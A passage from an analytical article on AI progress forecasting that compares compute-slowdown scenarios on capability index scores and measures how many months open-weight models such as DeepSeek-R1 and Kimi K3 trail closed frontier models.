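| Compute moved to better uses, which run out by 2028 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 202 |
| Slower compute growth takes a year to have an effect | 14 | 14 | 9 | 207 |
| Reasoning was a one-off gain that ends in 2026 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 184 |

The last three rows assume that progress slows in proportion to compute. The one-off row also assumes that progress returns to the rate it had before reasoning models. These are simplified cases, and more than one explanation could be right. For example, a developer could find another use for compute just as the gains from reinforcement learning ended.

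If a one-off gain had ended, the index could probably show it by 2028, when the score would be at least 13 points lower than in the other cases. It would be much harder to tell whether compute had moved or its effect had only been delayed, because those two forecasts are only 5 points apart even at the end of 2029. By comparison, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a leading model at the end of 2026 is about 10 points wide.

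Of the four claims, the claim that capability doesn't depend on compute has the weakest support. In each period, either compute kept growing by a broader measure or developers moved it to a more useful task. The claim fits the evidence better when it is limited to one input, such as the largest run in any field or the final run of a particular model. The evidence for a one-off gain is stronger, but the timing of that gain is unclear. GPT-6 Astra was still on the trend about a year after Epoch AI warned that rapid growth in post-training might last only another year.

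### What developers with less money can do

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them, provide another test. Many of their developers have much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so if capability depended mainly on spending, their models should be far behind.

In practice, they have stayed within months of the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months. We can also use ECI scores to find when a closed model first did at least as well as each of these open-weight models:

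| Open-weight model | Release | Score | First closed model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

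The individual lags are uncertain. For example, Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of almost 5 points, or more than four months of progress at the recent rate.

DeepSeek shows how weakly a model's capabilities can depend on the cost of its final training run. The run for the model that DeepSeek-R1 was built on cost about $6 million at rental prices, or about 3% of the $200 million that Epoch AI uses for GPT-4.5 in an illustration. If training costs rise 3.5x a year and a developer can only match models that cost no more than its own, a gap that large would put it almost three years behind. But DeepSeek-R1 was about a month behind o1, and it scored 2 points higher than GPT-4.5, which came out a month after R1.

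But matching a result is easier than reaching it first. The leading lab has to test many ideas without knowing which will work, and such experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Other developers know the result is possible, can often learn the method from papers or products, and can sometimes distill the leader's model. These advantages help explain the fast catch-up that MIRI measured. The leading lab would have no better model to copy if its budget stopped growing.

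We also can't infer from the lag how quickly the followers would advance if the leaders slowed. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, the scores of these open-weight models rose about 12 points a year, close to the frontier's 14. If the frontier slowed to 9 points a year and the followers kept rising by 12, they would close the 5-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 in less than two years. But they could keep that pace only if they had methods left to copy or enough compute to find new ones. As they caught up, finding new methods would cost them as much as it costs the leading labs.
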